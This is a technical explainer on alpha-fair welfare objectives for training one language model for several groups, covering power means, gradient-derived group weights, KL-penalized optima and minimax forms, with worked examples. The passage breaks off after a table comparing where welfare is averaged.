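# Alpha-fair policy optimization: how the welfare objective sets each group's weight, and how to compute the policy

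## Policies, group utilities and alpha-fair welfare

Alpha-fair policy optimization is a method for training one system, typically a language model, to serve several groups of people who want different things from it. To score a candidate system, the method calculates the average reward each group would get, then combines those averages with a formula in which a gain to a badly served group counts for more than an equal gain to a well served one. A single exponent, α (alpha), sets how much more. At α = 0 the formula is a plain sum, and as α grows without limit, only the worst-served group matters. Economists and network engineers used the formula to divide income or bandwidth long before anyone applied it to language models, where the developer instead chooses a probability distribution over pieces of text.

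### From responses to group utilities

A language model answers a prompt $x$ by sampling a response $y$, so the same prompt can lead to different responses. The model's policy, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, gives the probability of each response to a given prompt. Training the model changes its policy.

To say which changes are improvements, developers need a score for each response, and they usually learn one from people's choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A starting model writes two answers to a prompt and a human labeler picks the better one. After many such comparisons the developers fit a reward model $r(x,y)$, a function that makes the observed choices likely under the assumption that

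$$\Pr(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))\right)}.$$

The higher-reward option is therefore almost certain to be chosen when the gap in reward is large, and the two options are equally likely when their rewards are equal. The formula depends only on this gap, so comparisons alone cannot determine where the zero of the reward scale lies.

If the developers also record which group each labeler belongs to, they can fit a separate reward model $r_g$ for each group $g$. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, study this setting. They look for one collective policy, and they measure what it is worth to a group by the group's expected reward:

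$$U_g(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r_g(x,y)\right].$$

This number is the group utility. It averages over the prompts that users send and over the responses that the policy gives to them.

A small example makes the conflict between groups concrete. Take a single prompt with two possible responses, A and B, and two groups of equal size with these rewards:

| | Response A | Response B |
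|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Group 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

A policy here is just one number, the probability $p$ of answering A. The group utilities are

$$U_1 = p + 0.2(1-p) = 0.2 + 0.8p, \qquad U_2 = 0.3p + 0.6(1-p) = 0.6 - 0.3p.$$

Every increase in $p$ raises group 1's utility, from 0.2 at $p = 0$ to 1 at $p = 1$, and lowers group 2's, from 0.6 to 0.3.

### Why one model needs a rule for combining utilities

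When both groups must share the model, we have to decide whether $U = (1, 0.3)$ is better or worse than $U = (0.5, 0.5)$. A social welfare function is a rule that turns a list of utilities into one number, so that any two lists can be compared. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, propose maximizing such a function as a general way to build fairness into AI systems.

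Developers who fit a single reward model to everyone's pooled comparisons implicitly choose a welfare function. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the fitted model reproduces the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. It also proves a lower bound on the distance between the fitted reward parameters and those that would suit a given group. The bound grows as the group's preferences differ more from the others' and shrinks as its share of the data rises, so small groups with unusual preferences fare worst. In the paper's experiment on film reviews, most simulated labelers cared about positive sentiment and a minority cared about brevity. The model trained on the pooled data produced very positive text with no regard for brevity. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) also attributes the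 bias to a training objective that favors more common preferences, and adds that the bias can compound when a reward model guides an agent through many steps.

Pooling can also remove the information needed to find a compromise. Zhong and colleagues give an example with three responses, in which half the population has rewards 1, ½ and 0 for A, B and C, and the other half has the reverse. In the pooled data every pair of responses splits fifty-fifty, so a single reward model gives all three the same reward, and an arbitrary choice among them may select A or C, which gives half the population a reward of 0. With a separate reward model for each half, a welfare function that favours balance selects B, which gives each half ½. This result depends on their restriction to policies that always give the same response. A policy that chooses between A and C by a fair coin toss also gives each half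 an expected reward of ½, so any welfare function of expected utilities scores it the same as B.

### The alpha-fair sum and the power mean

Give each group a positive population weight $w_g$, fixed in advance, such as its share of the users. The alpha-fair sum of the utilities is

$$S_\alpha(U) = \begin{cases} \displaystyle\sum_g w_g \frac{U_g^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}, & \alpha \ge 0,\ \alpha \ne 1,\\[2ex] \displaystyle\sum_g w_g \log U_g, & \alpha = 1.\end{cases}$$

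The utilities must be positive so that the logarithms and negative powers are well defined. For any α above 0, the function applied to each utility is concave, so an extra unit of utility adds less to the sum the more the group already has.

Chen and Hooker (2020), in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model*, express the alpha-fair trade-off between groups as a rate of exchange. If group $j$ is better off than group $i$ and their population weights are equal, a small gain to $i$ justifies a loss to $j$ up to $(U_j/U_i)^\alpha$ times as large. With utilities of 1 and 0.3, it justifies a loss up to 3.3 times as large at α = 1 and 11 times as large at α = 2. The rate follows from the gradient of the welfare sum, in which each group $g$ has weight $w_g U_g^{-\alpha}$.

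Much of the literature on language models writes the objective as a power mean instead, with population weights that add up to one:

$$M_\alpha(U) = \left(\sum_g w_g U_g^{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/(1-\alpha)}, \qquad M_1(U) = \prod_g U_g^{w_g}.$$

The two formulas rank utility lists in the same order. For α ≠ 1, substituting one into the other gives $M = ((1-\alpha)S)^{1/(1-\alpha)}$. When α is below 1, this is an increasing function of $S$ because both the factor $1-\alpha$ and the exponent are positive. When α is above 1, multiplying by the negative factor $1-\alpha$ reverses the order, and raising the result to a negative power reverses it back. At α = 1, $M = e^S$, which is also increasing.

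The power mean $M$ is easier to interpret than the sum $S$ because it is in units of utility. If every group has utility 0.5, then $M = 0.5$ for any α, and doubling everyone's utility doubles $M$. In the example at α = 2, with weights of one half, always answering A gives $S = -2.17$ and $M = 0.46$, while the policy that equalizes the two groups gives $S = -2.04$ and $M = 0.49$. Both formulas rank the equalizing policy higher, but only the values of $M$ can be read as utilities.

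The sources use different notation. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) uses α as above. Zhong and colleagues use α for the exponent written here as $1-\alpha$, so their utilitarian case is 1 and their worst-off case is minus infinity. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) calls this exponent $p$.

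### What α does: 0, 1, 2 and infinity

At α = 0 the power mean is the ordinary average, and maximizing it is the utilitarian rule. In the example the average is $0.4 + 0.25p$, which is largest at $p = 1$. Moving one percentage point of probability from B to A raises group 1's utility by 0.008 and lowers group 2's by only 0.003, so the utilitarian policy always answers A and group 2 gets 0.3, its lowest possible utility. Xiong and Singh observe that nearly all earlier work on training with several objectives combined them linearly.

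At α = 1, the welfare objective is a sum of logarithms, and with equal weights, maximizing it is equivalent to maximizing the product of the utilities. Economists call this objective Nash welfare, after John Nash's theory of bargaining, and engineers call it proportional fairness. It depends on percentage changes in utility, so a 10 per cent gain for one group offsets a loss of about 10 per cent for another group of the same size. *TriAlign* (2026), a method for personalized alignment, uses this objective because maximizing the average return may favour majority or high-performing groups. It adds a small constant inside each logarithm for numerical stability.

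At α = 2 the power mean is the harmonic mean, $1/\sum_g (w_g/U_g)$. *Lower Bounds for the Fair Resource Allocation Problem* (Allybokus, Avrachenkov and colleagues, 2018) lists it as the minimum-delay rule. The name fits data networks, where a file of unit size takes time $1/U$ to cross a connection of speed $U$, so maximizing $-\sum_g w_g/U_g$ minimizes the weighted transfer time.

As α tends to infinity, the power mean tends to the smallest utility, regardless of the population weights. Maximizing the smallest utility is the maximin rule, often linked to the philosopher John Rawls. In the example, raising $p$ increases group 1's utility, $0.2 + 0.8p$, and reduces group 2's, $0.6 - 0.3p$. The smaller of the two is therefore highest where they are equal, at $p = 4/11 \approx 0.364$, which gives each group a utility of about 0.491.

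| α | Power mean | Best $p$ | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $U_1+U_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | arithmetic mean | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 1 | geometric mean | 0.875 | 0.9 | 0.338 | 1.238 |
| 2 | harmonic mean | 0.605 | 0.684 | 0.419 | 1.102 |
| ∞ | minimum | 0.364 | 0.491 | 0.491 | 0.982 |

For every α up to about 0.81, the best policy is still to answer A every time, because the exchange rate is too low to offset the advantage that A gives group 1. Over the whole range of α, group 2 gains 0.191 and group 1 loses 0.509.

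Whether greater fairness justifies a loss in total utility is a moral question that the mathematics does little to settle. Chen and Hooker object that α has no apparent meaning outside the formula, so a decision-maker has no obvious way to choose it. They are also unpersuaded by the bargaining arguments for α = 1, because the standard derivation relies on an axiom that arguably rules out comparing one party's utility with another's, and fairness requires such comparisons.

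The choice of α may matter little in some applications. Bakker and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model to write statements that small groups of people with opposed political views could endorse. A reward model predicted each person's agreement with 16 candidate statements, and the statement with the highest power mean of these predictions was selected. When they compared welfare functions, they found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement. Sixteen candidates from one model may offer too few trade-offs for α to matter, which would make this weak evidence about training a policy directly.

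### Origins in network capacity

The name comes from the problem of dividing bandwidth among connections that share links. *Rate control in communication networks* (Kelly, Maulloo and Tan, 1998) analysed algorithms that converge to the proportionally fair division, and *Fair End-to-End Window-Based Congestion Control* (Mo and Walrand, 2000) generalized proportional fairness to the family indexed by α. Suppose one connection crosses two links of capacity 1, each of which also carries a local connection. Maximizing total traffic gives the long connection nothing, proportional fairness (α = 1) gives it a third of each link, and maximin gives it half.

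*Width-Independence Beyond Linear Objectives* (Diakonikolas, Fazel and Orecchia, 2018) traces the function back to the economist Anthony Atkinson, who used α as a measure of inequality aversion when ranking income distributions. The paper also gives a reason to prefer this family to other concave functions. Up to constants, this family is the only one for which scaling all resources by a common factor scales the optimal shares by the same factor.

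### The KL penalty and the optimum for a single reward

Developers rarely maximize reward alone. A reward model is a fitted approximation, reliable mainly on text like the text it was trained on, and a policy that pursues it without restraint can drift into regions where the scores are wrong or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The usual safeguard is a charge for moving away from the starting model, called the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The charge is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for one prompt is

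$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi\,\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ inside the sum are the probabilities that the two policies give to response $y$. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Suppose the reference policy in the example is uniform, with probability ½ on each response. The divergence is then 0 at $p = ½$ and reaches its maximum, $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, when the policy always gives the same response.

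For a single reward $r$, the training problem is to maximize $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, where the positive number β sets the strength of the penalty and the divergence is averaged over prompts. The solution has a known form, which Rafailov and colleagues take as their starting point:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}{Z(x)}.$$

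Here $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) states the conditions under which this maximizer is unique, chiefly that the policies give positive probability to the same responses and that $Z(x)$ is finite. Multiplying the reward and β by the same factor doesn't change the policy, because it depends only on their ratio.

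If group 1 were the only group in the example, the odds of A over B would be $\exp(0.8/\beta)$. The model would answer A 69 per cent of the time with β = 1, and more than 99.9 per cent of the time with β = 0.1. If group 2 were the only group, the model would answer A 43 per cent of the time with β = 1.

With several groups, the objective is the welfare, $S_\alpha(U(\pi))$ or $M_\alpha(U(\pi))$, minus the penalty $\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}$. The sum and the power mean are not interchangeable at a given β. They order utility lists identically but measure improvements on different scales, while the penalty stays the same size. At α = 2, with a power mean near 0.5, a small improvement raises $M_\alpha$ about a quarter as much as $S_\alpha$, so the same β keeps the policy closer to the reference when the objective uses $M_\alpha$.

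The exponential formula applies directly in the utilitarian case, because a weighted average of the groups' expected rewards equals the expectation of their weighted average reward. That weighted average reward, which is 0.65 for A and 0.4 for B in the example, serves as the single $r$. For any α above 0, the objective applies the concave function to each group's utility after averaging over responses, so how much a group's reward should count depends on the utility the policy already gives that group.

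## The group weights contained in the gradient

Training improves a policy by changing the model's parameters in many small steps. Each step follows the gradient of the objective, the direction in which the objective rises fastest. For an alpha-fair objective, the gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the groups' utilities. Each group's weight in this sum depends on α and the population weights $w_g$, which the developer chooses, and on the current utilities.

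### Deriving the weights

Let θ stand for the model's parameters. Welfare depends on θ only through the utilities, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta S_\alpha = \sum_g \frac{\partial S_\alpha}{\partial U_g}\,\nabla_\theta U_g = \sum_g w_g U_g^{-\alpha}\,\nabla_\theta U_g .$$

The derivative of $U^{1-\alpha}/(1-\alpha)$ is $U^{-\alpha}$ and the derivative of $\log U$ is $U^{-1}$, so the formula also holds at α = 1. The factor in front of $\nabla_\theta U_g$ is the group's endogenous weight, $\lambda_g$. Economists call a quantity endogenous when it is determined by solving a problem rather than supplied as an input, as $w_g$ is.

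The power mean needs one more step, because an outer power surrounds the sum:

$$\frac{\partial M_\alpha}{\partial U_g} = \Big(\sum_h w_h U_h^{1-\alpha}\Big)^{\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}} w_g U_g^{-\alpha} = w_g\left(\frac{U_g}{M_\alpha}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

The last equality holds because the sum in brackets equals $M_\alpha^{1-\alpha}$. The power mean's weights are therefore the sum's weights multiplied by a common factor, $M_\alpha^{\alpha}$, so the two gradients point in the same direction. In the running example, always answering A gives utilities of 1 and 0.3. At α = 2, the weights are 0.5 and 5.56 for the sum, and 0.107 and 1.183 for the power mean. In both cases, group 2's weight is 11.1 times group 1's.

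The power mean's weights stay the same when all utilities double, whereas the sum's weights shrink by a factor of $2^\alpha$. The power mean's weights also satisfy $\sum_g \lambda_g U_g = M_\alpha$, so the weighted sum of utilities equals the welfare value.

The weights can go straight into the reward. Since $\nabla_\theta \pi = \pi\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi$, the gradient of one group's utility is the average of $r_g(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. Adding up the groups gives

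$$\sum_g \lambda_g \nabla_\theta U_g = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_g \lambda_g r_g(x,y)\Big)\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

Each training step is therefore an ordinary reinforcement-learning step on a single blended reward, $\sum_g \lambda_g r_g$. At α = 2, when the model always answers A, the power-mean weights give A a blended reward of 0.46 and B one of 0.73, so the next step shifts probability towards B. The population weights alone would give A 0.65 and B 0.4. As the probability of A falls, group 1's utility falls and group 2's rises, and the two blended rewards move closer until they are equal at $p = 0.605$.

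*Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues, 2021) uses this gradient to train teams of agents that serve many users. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ganesh and Aggarwal, 2026) derives it for any smooth concave function of several expected returns and analyses the bias that arises from computing the weights from sampled utilities.

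Code that uses the blended reward must hold the weights constant while it differentiates. If the objective is entered as $\sum_g \lambda_g U_g$ with the sum's weights, and the software differentiates through $\lambda_g$ too, the gradient is $1-\alpha$ times the correct one, because the expression equals $\sum_g w_g U_g^{1-\alpha}$. At α = 1 the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change. At α = 2 the gradient has the wrong sign, so training favours lower utilities. The power mean's weights don't cause this error when the utilities are exact, because $\sum_g \lambda_g U_g$ is then $M_\alpha$ itself. *APPA* (2026), a method for training language models on several groups' feedback, computes its group weights from past rewards and holds them fixed within each iteration.

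Saez and Stantcheva (2013), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, warn of the same problem in tax policy. If a government maximizes a weighted sum whose weights depend on the tax system, it also counts changes in the weights as gains or losses and may choose an outcome that is worse for everyone.

### What the ratio of two weights means

The ratio of two groups' weights is the exchange rate that Chen and Hooker give, with the population weights now included. A small change that costs group $j$ $k$ units of utility for each unit that group $i$ gains raises welfare as long as

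$$k < \frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_j} = \frac{w_i}{w_j}\left(\frac{U_j}{U_i}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The table shows this limit for several values of α when the population weights are equal.

| $U_j/U_i$ | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 | α = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.05 | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.61 | 2.59 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.22 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 7.59 | 57.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 2 | 4 | 32 | 1,024 |
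| 3.33 | 1 | 1.83 | 3.33 | 11.1 | 412 | 169,351 |

A developer can't judge whether a given α is strong without knowing how far apart the groups' utilities are. If two groups' utilities differ by a tenth, even α = 10 is only a moderate preference for the worse-off group, but if the utilities are 1 and 0.3, the same α is close to maximin.

These rates apply only to small changes, because the ratio changes with the utilities. At α = 2, with utilities of 1 and 0.3, the table's rate is a loss to group 1 of 11.1 times group 2's gain. But if group 2's utility rises from 0.3 to 0.4, the alpha-fair sum stays the same when group 1's utility falls from 1 to 0.545, a loss of only 4.5 times the gain.

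The example also shows how α and the available policies together determine the weights. Moving probability from B to A raises group 1's utility 8/3 times as much as it lowers group 2's, whatever α is. If the best policy uses both answers, moving probability in either direction cannot raise welfare, so group 2's weight must be 8/3 times group 1's. This condition, $(U_1/U_2)^\alpha = 8/3$, holds at the optimum for every finite α above about 0.81. Group 1 then has 2.67 times group 2's utility at α = 1 and 1.63 times at α = 2, and the two utilities converge as α grows.

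### Why an alpha-fair optimum also maximizes a weighted sum

The frozen-weight problem of a policy is the utilitarian problem of maximizing $\sum_g \lambda_g U_g(\pi)$ over $\pi$, with each $\lambda_g$ held constant at that policy's endogenous weight. A policy maximizes alpha-fair welfare if and only if it solves its own frozen-weight problem.

To prove this, let $\pi^*$ be a policy with positive utilities $U^*_g$ and weights $\lambda^*_g$, and let π be any other policy. A mixture that uses π with probability $t$ and $\pi^*$ otherwise is also a policy. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities of the responses, so the mixture gives group $g$ the utility $U^*_g + t\,(U_g(\pi) - U^*_g)$. As $t$ rises from zero, welfare therefore changes at the initial rate

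$$\sum_g \lambda^*_g\,\big(U_g(\pi) - U^*_g\big).$$

If $\pi^*$ maximizes welfare, this rate cannot be positive for any $\pi$, so no policy has a higher weighted sum than $\pi^*$ under the weights $\lambda^*$. Therefore $\pi^*$ solves its own frozen-weight problem.

The converse uses concavity. A concave function never rises above its tangent, so

$$S_\alpha(U(\pi)) \le S_\alpha(U^*) + \sum_g \lambda^*_g\,\big(U_g(\pi) - U^*_g\big).$$

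If $\pi^*$ solves its own frozen-weight problem, the last term is zero or negative for every $\pi$, so no policy has higher welfare. The same proof works for the power mean, which is also concave. It also works with a KL penalty, which is convex in the policy, provided that the frozen-weight problem includes the penalty.

A similar result holds in tasks with many steps. In these tasks, an agent's expected return is not linear in its policy, but it is linear in the occupancy measure, which records how often the agent takes each action in each state. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) restates a theorem by Geist and colleagues for concave functions of this measure. The setting is a large population of identical agents, each of which takes the population's overall behaviour as given and receives the gradient of the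 objective at that behaviour as its reward. A policy is optimal exactly when no single agent could get more reward by departing from it.

The largest possible gain from departing from a policy is called its exploitability. By the tangent inequality, exploitability also bounds how far the policy falls short of the best welfare. In the running example at α = 1, the sum's weights are 0.5 and 1.67 when the policy always answers A. Under these weights A is worth 1.0 and B is worth 1.1, so the exploitability is 0.1. The actual shortfall in $S_1$ is about 0.006, so the bound is valid but loose.

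### Neural networks and restricted policies

The proof requires every mixture of two policies to be available. Tossing a coin before each response to decide which of two language models answers mixes the models in the required way, because it averages each group's utility. Averaging the models' parameters generally does not average the utilities. Ganesh and Aggarwal accordingly note that the objective is non-concave in the parameters even though the welfare function is concave. The training problem in Zimmer and colleagues' work is convex in the utilities but generally not in the network parameters, although they describe it as convex because the welfare function is concave.

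For a network, the gradient of welfare still equals the gradient of the frozen-weight objective at any θ, so if one is zero, the other is too. But a policy at which the gradient is zero may not be good. For example, in a toy model with one parameter, θ, the probability of A is $p = \theta^2$. At θ = 0 both groups' utility gradients are zero, so training stops there for any weights. The resulting policy always chooses B, which gives the lowest welfare of any policy at α = 1.

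Even the claim about true optima can fail when the set of policies is restricted. Suppose the model must always give the same answer, as in the setting of Zhong and colleagues. At α = 1 the better choice is A, because the product of utilities is 0.3 for A and 0.12 for B. But B has the higher weighted sum when the weights are frozen at A's values, as calculated above, and A has the higher weighted sum when they are frozen at B's. Repeatedly recomputing the weights and solving again would therefore alternate between the two policies forever.

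According to *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026), Zhang and colleagues proved that gradient methods converge globally by exploiting the hidden convexity of optimizing over occupancy measures. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) states that this convergence holds only under certain conditions. Those conditions may not hold when a large language model is trained on a limited set of prompts.

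### When the weights leave the policy undetermined

Even when every mixture is available, solving the frozen-weight problem may fail to recover the alpha-fair policy. At α = 1 with no KL penalty, the optimum in the running example is $p = 0.875$, with utilities of 0.9 and 0.3375 and weights of 0.556 and 1.481. With these weights frozen, the objective is

$$0.556\,(0.2 + 0.8p) + 1.481\,(0.6 - 0.3p) = 1 \quad \text{for every } p.$$

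The gain to group 1 from a higher $p$ cancels the loss to group 2, so every policy scores the same. The alpha-fair optimum, $p = 0.875$, is a solution, as the equivalence guarantees, but so is always answering B. A solver given only the weights could return any policy. If group 2's weight is slightly above 8/3 of group 1's, the only solution is to always answer B, and if it is slightly below, the only solution is to always answer A, so no pair of weights makes $p = 0.875$ the only solution.

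*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) proves the general version. Every fixed reward has an optimal policy that is deterministic, meaning it always takes the same action in a given state. But some concave objectives are maximized only by random policies, so no fixed reward can have the same set of optimal policies. The paper's method repeatedly changes the reward and averages the policies it finds.

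The tie does not occur when the optimum lies at a corner. At α = 0.5 the best policy always answers A, and the weights computed at that policy make A strictly better, so the frozen-weight problem has a single solution. A KL penalty also removes the tie, because it makes the objective strictly concave.

Every optimum that mixes A and B has the same weight ratio, 8/3, so the best policies for α = 1 and α = 2 solve the same utilitarian problem. So does the maximin policy, $p = 4/11$. The ratio alone therefore does not determine α.

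### The power mean as a minimum over weights

The power mean also has a formula in which the weights are the outcome of a minimization. Take any list of positive utilities $V$ and its weights $\lambda_g(V)$. The tangent to the power mean at $V$ lies on or above the function, and because $\sum_g \lambda_g(V)V_g = M_\alpha(V)$, the constant terms of the tangent cancel. This leaves

$$M_\alpha(U) \le \sum_g \lambda_g(V)\,U_g,$$

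with equality when $V = U$. Weights borrowed from another list of utilities can only overstate welfare, so the power mean is the smallest value that any such weights give.

The next step is to say which weights are allowed without mentioning $V$. Write each weight as $\lambda_g = w_g m_g$, where the multiplier $m_g = (V_g/M_\alpha(V))^{-\alpha}$ shows how far the group's weight departs from its population weight. Raising $m_g$ to the power $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ gives $(V_g/M_\alpha(V))^{1-\alpha}$, and the population-weighted average of these terms is one. Conversely, any positive multipliers with this property come from the utilities $V_g = m_g^{-1/\alpha}$. Larger multipliers only raise the sum, so allowing them changes nothing:

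$$M_\alpha(U) = \min_{m \ge 0}\ \sum_g w_g m_g U_g \quad\text{subject to}\quad \Big(\sum_g w_g m_g^{(\alpha-1)/\alpha}\Big)^{\alpha/(\alpha-1)} \ge 1.$$

The constraint is itself a power mean of the multipliers, with exponent $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$. The formula is a form of Hölder's inequality, and a lemma in *Borell–Brascamp–Lieb inequality with finitely many output functions* (2026) covers every α from zero to infinity. *On Hölder projective divergences* (2017) derives the ordinary and reverse versions of the inequality from the convexity of $-\log x$.

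One can read the formula as a game in which one player picks the policy to maximize the weighted sum and an opponent picks the multipliers to minimize it. The constraint limits which multipliers the opponent can pick, and a higher α loosens the constraint. The table shows the opponent's choice when the utilities are 1 and 0.3 and the population weights are equal.

| α | Constraint on the multipliers | Opponent's choice $(m_1, m_2)$ | Resulting value |
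|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | each at least 1 | (1, 1) | 0.65 |
| 1 | geometric mean at least 1 | (0.548, 1.826) | 0.548 |
| 2 | power mean with exponent ½ at least 1 | (0.213, 2.367) | 0.462 |
| ∞ | arithmetic mean at least 1 | (0, 2) | 0.3 |

At α = 0, the opponent's best choice is to set every multiplier to one, which leaves the utilitarian average. At α = ∞, only the average multiplier matters, so the opponent puts all the weight on group 2, which gives the minimum.

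*Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2024) builds a family of such games on John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. Here, a planner designs a world, and an adversary then sets the probability that the planner will lead each person's life. The planner should maximize the lowest utility if the adversary can choose any probabilities, and a utilitarian average if the probabilities are fixed in advance.

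A case between these extremes requires the adversary to give every group at least a fraction γ of a preset weight. The planner's objective then becomes γ times the average plus 1 − γ times the minimum. With γ = ½ and utilities of 1 and 0.3, the value is 0.475, close to the power mean at α = 2. However, the weights jump when a different group becomes the worst off, unlike the power mean's weights, which change smoothly.

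*Welfare Measure for Resource Allocation with Algorithmic Implementation* (Tampubolon and Boche, 2021) proves that a welfare function equals the lowest weighted average an adversary can reach by choosing weights from some closed convex set exactly when the function is monotone and concave, doubles when all utilities double, and satisfies two further conditions. The weights in that result sum to one, but the power mean's weights need not, because the power mean applies only to non-negative utilities and so is exempt from one of the conditions. In the α = 1 row of the table, the multipliers give weights of 0.274 and 0.913, which sum to 1.187, so the $\lambda_g$ are not probabilities.

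The alpha-fair sum does not double when utilities double, so its minimum form needs a penalty on the multipliers in place of the constraint. At α = 1, for instance,

$$\sum_g w_g\log U_g = \min_{m>0}\sum_g w_g\,(m_g U_g - 1 - \log m_g).$$

Zahavy and colleagues turn this more general form into a training algorithm with one player for the policy and one for the reward.

When all mixtures of policies are available, the value of the game is the same whichever player moves first. At α = 1, the opponent's best first move in the running example is $m = (0.612, 1.633)$, which holds every policy to 0.551, the power mean at $p = 0.875$. The opponent's optimal weights therefore give the best achievable welfare but do not determine $p$.

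### Whether the result is utilitarian

An alpha-fair optimum maximizes a weighted sum of utilities, but that alone does not make alpha-fairness a form of utilitarianism. When all mixtures are available, every policy that cannot be changed to help one group without hurting another maximizes some weighted sum. In the example, the maximin policy does so with weights of 3/11 and 8/11, although maximin is the usual alternative to utilitarianism.

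*Fair Classification and Social Welfare* (Hu and Chen, 2019) extends the point to classifiers trained to minimize prediction errors rather than to improve welfare. It treats each favourable decision as a good given to a person, and shows that a social planner with some set of welfare weights would make the same decisions. For divisible goods, each person's implied weight is inversely proportional to how much an extra unit of the good would raise that person's utility. If even an error-minimizing classifier has such weights, we can infer little about the ethics behind a policy from the fact that it has them.

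*Negishi Welfare Weights* (Stanton, 2009) describes weights that many climate-economy models use to freeze the current distribution of income between world regions. Without them, a model that maximizes global welfare would recommend equalizing incomes. According to Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, these weights multiply a policy's effect on each person's utility by that person's wealth, so someone ten times as wealthy counts ten times as much. Alpha-fair weights at α = 1 instead divide by utility, so a group with ten times the utility counts a tenth as much. Both methods maximize a weighted sum with weights taken from the distribution, but Negishi weights favour wealthier people and alpha-fair weights favour groups with lower utility.

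Classical utilitarianism gives everyone's utility the same weight, so it corresponds only to α = 0. Prioritarian views give extra weight to the badly off without ignoring anyone else, and Cousins places them between the utilitarian and maximin extremes. If $U_g$ measures how well a group's members fare, an alpha-fair objective with a positive, finite α is prioritarian.

The utilitarian label is easier to defend if $U_g$ measures something more like income. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* (2025) explains that a utilitarian welfare function can weight everyone's welfare equally and still respond to inequality, because an extra unit of consumption adds different amounts of welfare in rich and poor countries. Likewise, if a group's well-being is the logarithm of its expected reward, the α = 1 objective is a utilitarian sum of well-being, and the weight $w_g/U_g$ reflects how much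 well-being an extra unit of reward brings. The dispute over the name is therefore about what the reward measures, not about the value of α.

On either reading, the weights depend only on population weight, utility and α, and include no separate judgement of what a group deserves. Saez and Stantcheva instead start with the value that society puts on an extra dollar for each person, which may depend on the taxes the person pays or on family background. In one of their examples, people who cannot work keep their full weight, while people who would take a job if there were no benefits get a weight of zero. One can find fixed weights on utilities that would justify the resulting tax system, but only after solving for the optimum.

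A developer can use Saez and Stantcheva's freely chosen weights to evaluate small reforms, but cannot rank two local optima with them without an overall objective. The alpha-fair sum ranks any two policies, but it doesn't account for why a group's utility is low. Suppose one group wants abusive replies and the model refuses to write them. The group's measured utility is low, so its endogenous weight is high for any positive α. A developer who wants that demand to count for less must lower the group's population weight or change the reward model.

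## Choosing how to measure each group's utility

Adding a constant to one group's rewards doesn't change the best policy under a utilitarian objective, because that group's utility rises by the same amount under every policy. For any positive α, it can change the best policy, because the endogenous weight $w_g U_g^{-\alpha}$ depends on the level of utility. So before training, a developer must decide when to average rewards, where to set zero, and how large a unit of reward should be for each group.

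### Where to take the average

The objective described so far averages each group's reward over all prompts and responses, then applies the welfare function. We can call this whole-policy welfare. Per-prompt welfare averages over the possible responses to one prompt, applies the welfare function there, and then averages the results over prompts. Per-response welfare applies the function to the groups' rewards for each single response and takes the average last. With $r(x,y)$ for the list of the groups' rewards, the three measures are

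$$M_\alpha\big(\mathbb{E}_{x,y}[r(x,y)]\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}_x\big[M_\alpha(\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}[r(x,y)])\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[M_\alpha(r(x,y))\big].$$

They agree at α = 0. For positive α the power mean is concave, so taking the average later can only lower the value.

They can also lead to different policies. Suppose users send two prompts equally often, and each prompt has three answers. On prompt 1, answer A is worth 1 to group 1 and 0.1 to group 2, B is worth 0.1 and 0.9, and C is worth 0.5 to each. On prompt 2, the groups swap rewards. The table gives the welfare of three policies at α = 1. Bold marks the highest value that any policy can reach.

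| Policy | Whole-policy | Per-prompt | Per-response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | **0.550** | 0.316 | 0.316 |
| A 51%, B 49% | 0.525 | **0.524** | 0.308 |
| Always C | 0.500 | 0.500 | **0.500** |

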